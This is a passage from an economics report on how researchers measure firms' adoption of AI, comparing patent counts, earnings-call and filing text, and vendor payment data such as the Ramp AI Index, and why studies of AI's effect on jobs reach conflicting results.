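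Patent counts can identify firms that develop AI but miss those that buy it, and the two groups differ. The review *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) covers a study of French firms in 2018 in which those that developed their own AI were larger and younger than those that bought it. It also covers a study of 11 countries that found AI use concentrated in information technology and professional services. But patenting is most common in manufacturing, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Dynamics Statistics of Patenting Firms (BDS-PF)*.

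An insurer that uses a purchased language model to read every claim could be among the heaviest AI users in its industry without holding a single AI patent. Even an AI developer can have none. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has no AI patents or patent applications, according to *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release by the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS. A researcher who used patents to identify AI users would group xAI with firms that have never used AI.

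Patents can also lead to overestimates of a firm's AI use. Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents* reported that a Texas technology company sued Anthropic in November 2026 over patents on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of a text against one another. The patents don't show how much AI the company itself uses. Patents can change hands, so a firm with 40 AI patents might consist of a few lawyers who license them and use AI only to draft letters. Its patent record could look just like that of a firm that trains models every day.

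Some researchers use patents as a measure of adoption anyway. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) counts the AI patent applications of Chinese listed firms and their subsidiaries. *Artificial Intelligence, Lean Startup Method, and Product Innovations* (2025) uses patents to check a text-based measure of start-ups' AI capability, but only for start-ups with at least one patent. That restriction is sensible because many start-ups never apply for a patent, but it leaves the measure unchecked for the firms where patents are least informative.

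Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a firm's AI patents predict its own answer to a survey about AI use. The Census Bureau could probably run one, because it conducts BTOS and has a file that links patents to firms. The nearest evidence, on research spending, comes from *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of which public companies started paying for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Nearly tripling a company's accumulated research and development spending per employee was associated with a rise of at most 0.4 percentage points in its chance of first subscribing in a given year. The figure was 0.3 points when technology companies and research-heavy industries were excluded. So companies that do more research are somewhat more likely to buy AI, and patents may carry a little of the same information.

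### Counting AI patents

Neither the American nor the Chinese patent office has an official category for AI patents, so some researchers search for keywords or technical classification codes associated with AI, and others train a classifier. Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office hand-labelled a sample in eight areas of AI, such as speech and vision, then trained a neural network to sort about 15.4 million patents and published applications.

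Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, report that this official dataset has a precision of 40.5% and a sensitivity of 37.5%. Its accuracy is higher, at about 87%, only because most patents have nothing to do with AI. The three figures imply that about 11% of the test patents were AI patents, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 89% accurate.

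The official total could be nearly right even though the classifier makes many errors. For every 1,000 patents it flags, 405 are real AI patents and it misses another 675, so the true number is 1,080. That is only 8% more than the number flagged, because the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out. They don't cancel for a single firm. If the office's dataset credits a company with one AI patent, there is about a 40% chance that it is real.

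Fang and colleagues trained a newer language model on the same hand-labelled patents and reached 97.0% precision and 91.3% sensitivity on examples they had held back. Labelled examples are often clearer cases than the average patent, so the model probably does somewhat worse on the full collection. They also found that patents that only the new model flagged had closer citation links to undisputed AI patents than those that only the official classifier flagged.

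The choice of method still changes the count enormously. Baviskar, Branstetter and colleagues, in *Quantifying the impact of AI invention on productivity*, note that an earlier search by keywords and patent classes found fewer than 14,000 American AI patents for 1990 to 2014. Their own language models found 52,896 through 2018 if they had to be 95% confident and 146,952 if 70% was enough. The annual figures differ as well:

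| Source | Patents granted in | AI patents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | United States, 2023 | 48,197 |
| Stanford HAI | United States, 2024 | about 16,000 |
| Fang and colleagues | China, 2023 | 183,302 |
| Stanford HAI | China, 2024 | about 98,000 |
| Stanford HAI | World, 2024 | 131,121 |
| IFI CLAIMS | World, 2025 | 107,279 |

The annual figures from Fang and colleagues appear in SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*, a Stanford summary of their paper. China granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as the United States by their count, and about six times as many by Stanford HAI's. The sources define AI differently, so the last two rows don't show a fall in AI patenting. IFI CLAIMS's own worldwide count rose by 83% in three years.

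Changes in patenting over time are safer to compare within one source, and in the United States they don't follow AI use. IFI CLAIMS found that American AI patent grants had fallen by about 7% since 2023, although grants for generative AI rose by 11% in the latest year. Between autumn 2023 and autumn 2025, the share of firms reporting AI use in BTOS roughly doubled, with no change in the question's wording. The trends differ partly because a patent granted in 2025 usually comes from an application filed several years earlier.

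### Delay, secrecy and the AI labs

The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, but an applicant who seeks no protection abroad can ask the office to keep it secret until the patent is granted. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* counts applications instead of grants because approval can take several years. Databases add further delay, and the latest full year of patent data in Stanford HAI's 2026 report was 2024.

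The phrase method is even slower. If "generative AI" emerged in 2023, confirming that date would require filings through 2030, because Kalyani and colleagues' definition needs five more years of growth and they average each year's count with those of the two years on either side. Some of those filings would stay unpublished until mid-2032. By then, attorneys' use of AI to draft applications may also have changed the wording of patents for reasons unrelated to the inventions.

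The leading AI labs file very little. IFI CLAIMS counted these American AI applications for 2025:

| Company | US AI patent applications, 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI | 0 |

DeepSeek, the Chinese lab, holds no patents on its technology anywhere. IFI CLAIMS published its patent counts in July 2026, when most applications filed in late 2025 would still have been secret. They therefore probably cover applications published in 2025, which would mostly describe inventions first filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

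Google's total is about 25 times OpenAI's, which overstates the difference in how much AI research they do. The labs have good reasons not to patent. Competitors can learn how an invention works from the application, American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and a lab would struggle to prove that a rival had used its training method in private. Many companies rely on trade secrets instead. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets, partly because other legal protection for AI is limited.

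IFI CLAIMS describes some companies as holding only a few "defensive" patents. A company files these mainly to be able to countersue if a rival sues it, or to stop anyone else from patenting the same idea. If Anthropic's count rose from 7 to 70 next year, the most likely explanation would be new legal advice.

### When patents lead and when they lag

Patents appear before other signals when a technology is new and its first users have to build it themselves. Machine learning emerged in patents in 1994, well before the job advertisements of the 2010s that economists used to trace its spread. The emergence year is defined by later growth, so an economist in 1994 could not have identified it. Patents can also show where suppliers are investing. American applications for patents on AI agents rose by 40% in 2025, according to IFI CLAIMS.

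Patents lag AI use when firms adopt AI first and invent with it later. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, found that after adopting AI, firms produced more patents than non-adopters and employed more inventors. Studies that treat a firm's first AI patent as the start of adoption can therefore date adoption too late. Baviskar and colleagues found that productivity rose after a firm's first AI patent, but if the firm was already using AI by then, some of the gain may fall in the period they count as before adoption.

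The delay before patent applications are published matters a great deal for tracking AI labs. If research at a lab sped up sharply in December 2026, a patent application filed that month would normally stay secret until June 2028, whereas a company might tell investors about an AI project within months. The delay hardly matters for tools that firms buy, since most buyers will never file a patent on them.

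## Earnings calls and company filings: separating talk from use

US-listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most large ones also hold quarterly earnings calls, where analysts can ask questions. These sources are much more current than patents, but an executive who mentions AI may be talking about a plan, a competitor or the future of the industry.

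### Sorting mentions by what they claim

*What Corporate AI Text Measures* (2026) classifies 185,551 corporate documents. Of these, 138,606 come from 6,934 American public firms during the years between 2015 and 2025 when they were listed. Each document goes into one of three categories:

- a substantiated claim about the firm's own AI, such as a description of a working system
- a weak claim about the firm's own AI, such as a tentative plan
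- no valid claim about the firm, for example because the document discusses another organisation's AI

Measured against human labels, a keyword search for substantiated claims had a precision of 0.493, so about half of its results were not substantiated claims. The full classification scheme raised precision to 0.940. The share of cases the keywords flagged exceeded the share with a substantiated claim by a median of 21.3 percentage points, more than the entire BTOS adoption rate for late 2025.

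The false positives also changed over time. In the early years, most were unrelated acronyms and similar accidents of wording. In a poultry producer's report, for example, "AI" can mean avian influenza. Later, most came from discussion of AI outside the firm, such as a bank's warning that criminals may use it. A researcher who filtered out the acronyms in 2016 and never updated the method would still have had a large overcount in 2024.

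Weak claims were a poor early warning of substantiated ones. Among firms that made a substantiated claim, 77.0% had not previously made a weak one, so a forecaster cannot expect companies to announce a plan before they report a system.

The researchers also compared their measure with Census and patent data. How well it agreed depended on how they combined the observations and which benchmark they used. This is unsurprising, because the BTOS rate depends on how firms are weighted, and patents miss most buyers of AI.

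They then tested which firms went on to publish AI patents. Earlier claims about a firm's own AI were associated with later patents, but keyword mentions had no detectable association. The three-category measure fitted the data better than keywords for the firms used to estimate the model, but it did not improve predictions for other firms. The researchers conclude that corporate text captures evidence of activity that firms choose to disclose, "rather than adoption itself".

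### Talk grew faster than reports of use

Karasan (2026), in *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, measured how much of the growth in AI talk described AI that firms were already using. The study covers 33,064 filings by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point between 2017 and 2025. A keyword search found 26,279 passages that mention AI. A passage counted as a report of use only if it identified the firm or one of its units, the technology and its application, and stated that the system was already running. A statement that a firm used machine learning to route customer requests qualified, but a statement that it planned to develop such a system did not.

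| | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI passages per 100 filings | 29.3 | 185.4 | 6.3-fold |
| Passages reporting use per 100 filings | 7.6 | 24.9 | 3.3-fold |
| Share of AI passages that report use | 25.8% | 13.5% | |

About 89% of the additional passages did not report current use, and few of them described plans or pilots. General or uncertain material grew from 66% to 81% of AI passages. Some of it may still be useful to investors, since it includes descriptions of risks and investments.

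Reports of use also rose later than talk. In 2023, AI passages rose from 44 to 71 per 100 filings, while reports of use stayed at about 9 before rising to 25 in 2024 and 39 in 2025. Someone tracking keywords would have dated the surge in reported use a year too early. The yearly figures are less reliable than the totals for each period because they depend more on the language model that classified the passages.

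That model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled 11.6% of the passages as reports of use. Karasan checked it against 1,000 passages that a human annotator had labelled, and found a precision of 80.6%, a sensitivity of 56.6% and a specificity of 97.3%. The correction formula for an imperfect proxy then gives

(0.116 + 0.973 − 1) / (0.566 + 0.973 − 1) = 16.5%

This matches Karasan's corrected figure, as expected, because both use the same labels. The model had wrongly accepted about 590 passages and missed about 1,890. Karasan also used the 1,000 passages to refine the model's instructions, so its true error rates are probably somewhat higher. One company can describe the same application several times, so the number of passages is not the number of firms or systems.

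### Dating adoption from earnings calls

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, used 340,361 earnings calls by more than 15,000 firms in over 90 countries to work out when individual firms adopted AI and what happened to their employment afterwards.

One study first kept every sentence that contained a term from a list, along with the sentences before and after it. The list includes Runway, the name of a video generator, and the search ignores capitals, so it would also match a phrase like "a long runway for growth." A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then classified each sentence in context as positive if the company was deploying, piloting or investing in AI, and as negative if the sentence was general commentary or a plan more than three months away.

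The model counted this sentence from the freight company XPO as AI use: "we deployed new AI-driven linehaul models". The linehaul models were meant to improve the flow of freight through XPO's network. The model rejected this sentence from GEE Group, a staffing company: "AI is top of mind for everyone today." It also counted a pilot of a customer service bot, although Karasan's definition would have excluded it.

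The model's labels matched human labels on 87.2% of 500 sentences. Agreement was between 94% and 100% where the model was most confident, but only 71% for positive sentences with a confidence score between 70 and 79.

Errors in classifying single sentences add up when whole calls are classified. In the March 2026 version of the study, the model had a precision of 0.831 and a sensitivity of 0.920, which implies that it wrongly accepted about 21% of the sentences that people had rejected. A call counted as positive if the model accepted any sentence in it, and calls with at least one listed term had an average of about five sentences containing one. If the errors were independent, a call with five remarks about AI that didn't show adoption would have a 68% chance of counting as evidence of adoption. Errors within one call are probably related, so the real chance is lower, but it could still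 be substantial.

Rice and Guerrini's remedy is to count a firm as an adopter only after two positive quarters in a row, and permanently from then on. This reduced adopters from 4,310 to 2,756, mostly by dropping firms with isolated remarks, such as a reply to an analyst's question. The rule works less well against firms that make empty remarks about AI every quarter. At the same error rate, a firm that makes five such remarks per call would have a 47% chance of being counted as an adopter in any given pair of quarters, and it gets a new chance every quarter.

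The share of listed firms with a positive quarter was tiny before 2018 and reached about 35% at the end of 2025. It was about 75% in technology and above 10% in every other sector. Under the two-quarter rule, about 43% of American firms, 32% of European firms and 86% of Chinese firms counted as adopters by then. The Chinese figure may partly depend on which Chinese companies hold calls that the database covers. The American figure is close to the 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees that reported AI use in BTOS in autumn 2026. But the dates differ by most of a year, and the match could be a coincidence.

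### What happened to jobs

To estimate the effect on employment, Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 adopters with firms in the same sector that never adopted AI. The firms in each pair had similar size, margins and growth over the two years before the adopter's start date. From the last quarter of 2022, the adopters' employment grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than their matches' (p = 0.02). Before then, the gap was 0.3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

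The economists read this as a sign that generative AI has begun to replace labour, but the evidence for a change around ChatGPT's release is weaker than this suggests, at least for employment. The two gaps differ by only 0.35 points and have standard errors of 0.30 and 0.42, so the same slowdown could have applied in both periods. The estimated effect also depends on the study design. The March version, which split firms by when they first disclosed AI use, found a gap of 1.7 points for firms that first disclosed it in 2023 or later and 0.5 points for earlier ones.

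Rice and Guerrini warn that mentions of AI on earnings calls are signals from managers and do not establish adoption. Random errors in classifying these mentions would also make the estimated effect too small. Consistent with this, the estimated slowdown over the whole period roughly doubled, from 1.4 to 2.7 points, when they accepted only sentences with a confidence score of at least 90.

Non-random errors could push the estimate the other way. A firm that already plans to cut staff may credit AI on its earnings call rather than admit to weak demand. Its employment would then fall after it started talking about AI, even if AI had no effect. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that unobserved restructuring plans could coincide with AI disclosure, and that higher interest rates and wider cost-cutting after 2022 could also confound the result. Matching firms on past growth doesn't account for restructuring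 plans, because they concern future staffing.

### A measure without keywords

Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, took a different approach for the Federal Reserve and compared earnings calls with research papers. A language model turned each answer on a call into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same for the abstracts of highly cited computer science papers from the previous three years. A firm's score for the quarter is the average similarity between its answers and the average paper:

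score = sum of (similarity of each answer to the average paper) / number of answers

Because the papers change every year, nobody has to update a list of terms. Firms with higher scores had higher market valuations even after Soto controlled for how often they said "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and the count of those terms added almost nothing. Industries where the scores rose most after ChatGPT's release reported more AI use in BTOS in 2024.

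Like a patent count, the score is a better guide to who develops AI than to who uses it. Answers from the chipmaker Nvidia and from Cerence, which makes AI software for cars, were among the highest-scoring.

Studies of AI and jobs have used different measures and reached different results. Soto found no significant effect on employment, and Rice and Guerrini found slower growth. Babina and colleagues, who used résumés to measure AI investment in the 2010s, found faster growth. The studies also cover different periods, which may explain part of the difference. But in a later survey, *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, Babina (2026) argues that the choice of data can change a study's conclusions, because some datasets capture what firms do and others what investors perceive.

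### Expected gains and measured gains

Most of what executives say about AI and productivity concerns future gains. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyzes about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 American firms from 2000 to 2025, using a language model to classify 910,955 sentences about productivity. About 15% of these sentences mentioned AI by the end of 2025, up from nearly none before ChatGPT. About 95% of the sentences that mentioned AI referred to future gains, compared with roughly three quarters of those that did not. The proportion was similar in 2023 and 2025, so executives had not shifted towards reporting results.

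That finding is about gains, not use. An executive who says a new AI tool will make engineers faster may have already installed it. The economists also give no error rate for the model's classification of tense. Still, the sentences about AI were more optimistic, with 95% describing productivity as rising, compared with 75% of the rest.

Investment banks have tried the stricter test of whether a company quantifies its gains from AI. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026), an Investing.com article, reports that in Goldman Sachs's count for the second quarter of 2026, 11% of S&P 500 companies quantified the effect of AI on a specific use, such as coding or customer support, and 2% quantified its effect on earnings. Fortune (2026) reported in March that an earlier Goldman count put these shares at 10% and 1%.

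Morgan Stanley got a much higher figure for a similar question. Axios' *Corporate AI adoption is getting real* reports that the bank used AI to read transcripts and found that 25% of S&P 500 companies mentioned at least one quantifiable effect of AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 13% a year before. Hasbro, for example, said that AI had cut the time from a toy's concept to a physical prototype by about 80%. Simple mentions of AI are far more common. *Highest Number of S&P 500 Earnings Calls Citing "AI"* (Butters, 2025) reports that FactSet, a financial data company, found the term on 306 calls by S&P 500 companies in the autumn of 2025.

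| What the company did on its call | S&P 500 companies | Count by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the term "AI", autumn 2025 | about 60% | FactSet |
| Talked about AI, early 2026 | 70% | Goldman Sachs |
| Gave any quantifiable effect, first quarter of 2026 | 25% | Morgan Stanley |
| Quantified a specific use, second quarter of 2026 | 11% | Goldman Sachs |
| Quantified the effect on earnings, second quarter of 2026 | 2% | Goldman Sachs |

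A company that gives a figure for a specific use almost certainly has the AI system, so this test should have high precision, but its sensitivity is very low. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, an average of 69% of firms used AI. If the share is at least that high in the S&P 500, the 11% of companies that give such a figure would be at most about one in six of the index's AI users.

Goldman's strategists found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in earnings growth between the companies that quantified productivity gains and the rest. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Spending Not Boosting Corporate Earnings* (2026) gives medians of 17% and 14%. In a sample of the world's largest companies, Galani likewise found no material link between the frequency of AI disclosure and short-term changes in revenue, profit or employment. The reported gains may still be real,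 since faster coding can have too small an effect to change a large firm's earnings.

The gap between talk and use can also look larger than it is. Goldman found that half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, discussed AI, and Fortune's article compares this with the Census result that fewer than 20% of establishments use it. Listed companies are much larger than the typical business in the survey, so much of that gap would probably remain even if every executive spoke accurately.

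### Exaggeration and AI washing

Companies spend heavily on AI and want investors to approve, which gives them a reason to promote even small projects. Exaggerating AI use is called *AI washing*. Karasan cites recent studies that compared what firms said about AI with their investment or hiring and found that the two did not match.

Companies probably exaggerate more on calls than in filings. The Irish Times' *Top companies keep talking about AI* (2025), which carries a Financial Times analysis of both, notes that filings must set out risks to the business and are therefore more cautious than executives' sales pitches. Annual reports are the better source for a researcher who wants fewer inflated claims, though they cover each firm once a year instead of four times.

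Regulators have pursued some of the clearest cases of companies overstating their use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000. Delphia had told clients that it used their data in its machine learning models, and the SEC found that it had not. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, although most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 US prosecutors and the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that contractors manually completed purchases that the company attributed to AI.

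Each of these companies made a specific claim that someone could check against its records. A remark that AI is "transforming how we work" is hard to disprove, and remarks like that are what inflate keyword counts. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) calls for more enforcement against AI washing. More enforcement would probably remove some false claims but not reduce the number of vague ones. It could even increase that number, because a lawyer worried about an SEC case may advise an executive to replace a checkable statement with a vague one.

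### Reasons to say nothing

Company silence leads to underestimates of AI use. A company that has halved the cost of a task with AI may not want competitors to copy it or customers to ask for a lower price. The law often allows it to say nothing, because American companies mainly have to disclose what is *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor's decision. A firm whose staff all use a chatbot may reasonably decide that this is not material. Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to define a material AI risk and to require a standing section on AI in annual reports, covering strategy, governance, risks and dependencies.

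*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in annual reports, adds that a company may say little because it has not recognised the issue, or say a lot because it faces more scrutiny or has a more sophisticated investor relations department. Some firms describe their AI in other words, such as "intelligent systems" or the name of their own software platform, which a keyword search misses. Karasan inserted test sentences to confirm that the search found the terms on its list, but this test cannot show how much AI use firms describe in other terms.

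Firms may also be disclosing less. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* finds that after ChatGPT's release, firms whose disclosures were more exposed to AI processing cut back on voluntary disclosure. The finding covers voluntary disclosure in general, so it doesn't show that firms became more reluctant to discuss AI in particular. If they did, text-based estimates would miss part of the rise in AI use.

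Better language models can reduce the errors from exaggeration, because they can distinguish a description of a working system from a slogan. They can do very little when nobody on the call mentions a system, and most private companies have no call transcripts. Changes to American law in 2012 made it easier for large private firms to stay out of public reporting, and Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse those changes.

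## Payments to AI vendors

Even companies that hold no earnings calls have to pay for ChatGPT subscriptions or model access. A payment processor can see which firms bought AI, when they started and how much they spent, whatever they say in public. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, publishes the best-known estimate of this kind, the Ramp AI Index.

### How Ramp builds the index

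Ramp's software reads the receipts and bills that customers upload and identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the items listed. According to Ramp (2026), its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and includes card payments, invoices and bank transfers. A firm of any size counts as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product, even if it buys only one $20 subscription.

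*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that, by this measure, 56.8% of the businesses used AI in October 2026. The September figure was 55.9%, up 12.1 points in a year. Adoption that month ranged from 33.0% in accommodation and food to 79.9% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. At 12 points a year, reaching 100% would take more than three years, although Ramp described adoption as "rapidly approaching 100%" in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

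Adoption rates count every firm that pays for AI equally, but spending varies widely among those firms. In October the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month. The top 10% spent a median of $801, and the top 1% spent about $10,200, more than 600 times as much as the median firm. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive.

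Spending is a good measure of how intensively firms use AI at one date but a poor one over time, because the price of AI keeps changing. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) estimates that the price per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process and vendors bill for) fell 41% from its peak in March 2026, to $0.68. At that price, a firm with a constant budget could buy about 70% more tokens than at the peak. In the four weeks to 23 October, token spending among firms that use Ramp's tracking product rose 8.9%, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%.

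The latest figures are also provisional. Ramp raised its July estimate for the top 1% from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee after late transactions arrived.

### Who is in the sample, and what never reaches it

The index covers Ramp's customers, who are not typical American businesses. In its original method note, Ramp (2025) accepted as "a fair criticism" that its customers are more likely to adopt AI.

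JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracked 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts and found that 17.7% had paid for AI at least once by the end of 2025. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) put adoption at 45% in November 2025, counting only firms that paid in that month. Ramp's rate was two and a half times as high despite its narrower definition of use, so almost all of the gap must come from which firms are in each sample.

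JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7% rate is close to the 17.8% in the Census Bureau's survey, BTOS, for the same period. The match is weaker support than it looks because the survey covers only businesses with employees, and the rate among those in the Chase data was 26.1%. The 26.1% also includes firms that paid once in 2023 and never again.

The sample has also grown, from the 30,000 businesses Ramp reported in spring 2025 to 85,000 in autumn 2026. Growth in the index understates growth at any given firm if the newcomers are less interested in technology than the early customers were, and overstates it if they are more interested. Ramp has also revised how it identifies AI vendors, so a figure published last year may not be comparable with one published now.

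Other gaps all push the estimate down:

- Free tools leave no payment. The St. Louis Fed, which added the series to its public database in October 2026, gives Google's Gemini as an example.
- AI inside other software arrives as part of a bill that the firm was already paying.
- Employees may pay for AI themselves, or use a private account for work.
- A firm may buy AI through a bank or card that Ramp does not handle.

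Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large these gaps are. In July 2026 about 16% of Chase's small business customers paid for AI with a Chase business credit card, while 83% of about 700 owners surveyed said their business used it. If the two groups were alike, card payments would have a sensitivity of 0.19. The comparison is inexact because the survey included owners who bank elsewhere and counted AI features built into other software. Even so, most of the AI use these owners reported evidently does not show up in business card payments.

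Payments can also overstate AI use. Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that a company may pay for a subscription that its staff rarely open. These errors are probably much less common than missed AI use, so the index is close to a lower bound for Ramp's own customers. It is far too high for American business as a whole if judged against BTOS, which stood at about 25% in autumn 2026.

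### Ramp's commercial interest

Ramp sells tools that firms use to pay AI vendors and, with Token Spend Management, to track their AI spending. It gains customers when finance departments worry about AI bills, and it gets free publicity when newspapers cite the index. These incentives do not always favour good news about AI, since Kharazian's letters in autumn 2026 were mostly about slowing growth in spending. A more practical problem is that Ramp publishes totals, not receipts, so outsiders cannot check how it classified a payment or recalculate the rate with different weights.

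### What happened to headcount after firms began to pay

The same records can show when each firm adopted AI, which surveys rarely can. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) links Ramp's payment records to workforce records from Revelio Labs, which assembles employment histories from online professional profiles. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio. Their sample follows 21,559 American firms monthly from January 2021 to February 2026.

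They use a stricter definition of adoption than the index. To screen out one-off experiments, they count a firm as adopting in the first month of its earliest run of three consecutive months with at least $100 of AI spending in each. By this definition, 5,633 firms adopted AI. The economists left out firms that were already paying for AI when Ramp began to see enough of their spending, because there was no period before adoption to compare with. The sample therefore misses some of the most enthusiastic users.

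Intensity is spending over those first three months, per employee:

intensity = AI spending in the first three months / (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

The top third of adopters count as high-intensity and the rest as low-intensity. The high-intensity group spent an average of $33.67 per employee per month, and the low-intensity group spent $2.78.

The economists compared each adopter with firms in the same intensity group that had not yet adopted but later did. In the two years after adoption, headcount at high-intensity adopters was on average 10.2% higher than at the comparison firms, and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Headcount at low-intensity adopters was 0.6% lower, with a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

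The 10.2% figure is an average over all the months since adoption. The gap grows throughout, from about 7% after six months to 32% after eighteen months and 57% after two years. The last figure is very uncertain because few firms have been paying that long. But a 57% gap would be an astonishing return on a tool that initially cost about $400 per employee per year, even if spending rose later, so something else was probably making these firms grow.

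The 10.2% figure applies to heavy spenders on AI, not to adopters in general. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* attributes it to "firms that adopt AI" before adding that heavy spenders account for all of it, and SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, presents it in much the same way. The average across all adopters is about 2.5% when weighted by number of firms and roughly zero when weighted by employees, because the heavy spenders are small and had only about 5% of the adopters' workers.

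Headcount also leaves out freelancers, so a firm can add employees while replacing people it used to pay by the job. Kharazian and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Stevens used Ramp data and found that firms that had relied on online freelance marketplaces later cut that spending and bought more AI. For each dollar less they spent on freelancers, they spent about three cents more on AI.

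### Three proxies, three answers

Studies based on job advertisements, earnings calls and payments have reached conflicting conclusions about what happens to jobs after a firm adopts AI.

| Proxy | Typical adopter | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrator postings (Hosseini and Lichtinger) | 546 employees on average | firms with no such posting | junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
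| Earnings calls (Rice and Guerrini) | listed company | similar listed firms that never adopted | employment growth about 0.7 points a year slower since late 2022 |
| Payments, high intensity (Kharazian and colleagues) | 27 employees on average | later high-intensity adopters | headcount 10.2% higher on average over two years |
| Payments, low intensity (Kharazian and colleagues) | 193 employees on average | later low-intensity adopters | no detectable change |

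Hosseini and Lichtinger found a decline only among juniors, which could occur at a firm whose total headcount rose. But the payments study found its largest gain in entry-level headcount, so the two results still conflict.

Both studies take their employment figures and seniority levels from Revelio, so a difference between data suppliers does not explain why their results differ. Any flaw in the shared data, such as young people updating their online profiles late, should affect both.

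### Which firms each proxy selects

A 27-person start-up holds no earnings calls, and it may never advertise for someone to integrate AI if its founders do that work. The three proxies therefore identify different companies. In the payments study, about 34% of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that venture-backed firms are under pressure to grow.

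Measuring intensity as spending per employee strengthens the selection effect. A five-person firm that spends the minimum $100 a month spends $20 per employee, while a firm with 193 employees would have to spend about $6,500 a month to reach the high-intensity group's average. High intensity therefore partly reflects small size, and the growth found in that group may be the ordinary growth of young companies.

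Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that executives at larger companies expect AI to reduce their workforces, while those at smaller ones expect modest gains. The payroll company Gusto found that small businesses had slightly more employees six months after shifting towards AI-exposed work, but it measured the kinds of jobs they had, not whether they used AI.

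Firm size can't fully explain the conflict. Rice and Guerrini found the clearest slowdown at mid-sized firms, measured by assets, with weaker and statistically insignificant effects at the smallest and largest. Industry doesn't explain the conflict either. The payments study found a statistically significant gain only in the information sector, where high-intensity adopters grew 13.4% more than their comparison firms. Rice and Guerrini found a larger slowdown among American technology companies (1.4 points a year over their whole period) than among the rest (0.8 points). Both results could occur if software start-ups were hiring while listed technology companies held back on hiring.

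Selection of firms looks like the most important reason for the conflict. This explanation fits the contrast between the payments study's two groups, since the low-intensity firms, which are closer in size to Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters, show no growth. The entry-level share of the workforce at those firms fell by half a percentage point, in the same direction as Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. The fall is small, though. Entry-level headcount at these firms was 1.7% lower, and the margin of error rules out a drop much larger than 5%.

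### When each proxy dates adoption

A firm might start paying for chatbot subscriptions in 2023, advertise for an integrator in 2024 and tell investors about a working system in 2025. The payments study would date the firm's AI adoption to 2023, and the earnings-call study would date it to 2025. If AI first helps a firm expand and only later replaces junior work, the payments study would capture the expansion and the earnings-call study would capture the job cuts.

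The evidence is against this as a full explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger found nothing unusual in junior employment during the two years before a firm's first integrator posting. If those firms had sharply increased junior hiring when they began paying for AI, some of the increase should have appeared in those years. Either the increase happened at different firms, or most adopters started paying at about the time they first advertised for an integrator.

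The timing of payments also matters because a firm chooses when to buy. A start-up that has just raised money may subscribe to coding tools in March and hire twenty people over the following year. The payments would come before the hiring even if the funding caused both. Kharazian and colleagues interpret the lag of six to twelve months before headcount rises as a learning curve, but recruiting after a funding round takes about that long too. In Ramp's summary of the study, Kharazian says that who funded a company predicts AI adoption better than its sector does, yet the study's main estimates adjust only for sector.

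### Whom each study uses as the comparison

Firms that adopt AI were usually already growing faster than other firms. In the payments study, median headcount growth in the year before adoption was 8.9% for high-intensity adopters and 5.4% for low-intensity adopters, compared with 1.6% for firms that never adopted. Even low-intensity adopters appear to gain 6.5% when compared with never-adopters, but that gain disappears when they are compared with later adopters. The economists therefore prefer later adopters as the comparison group.

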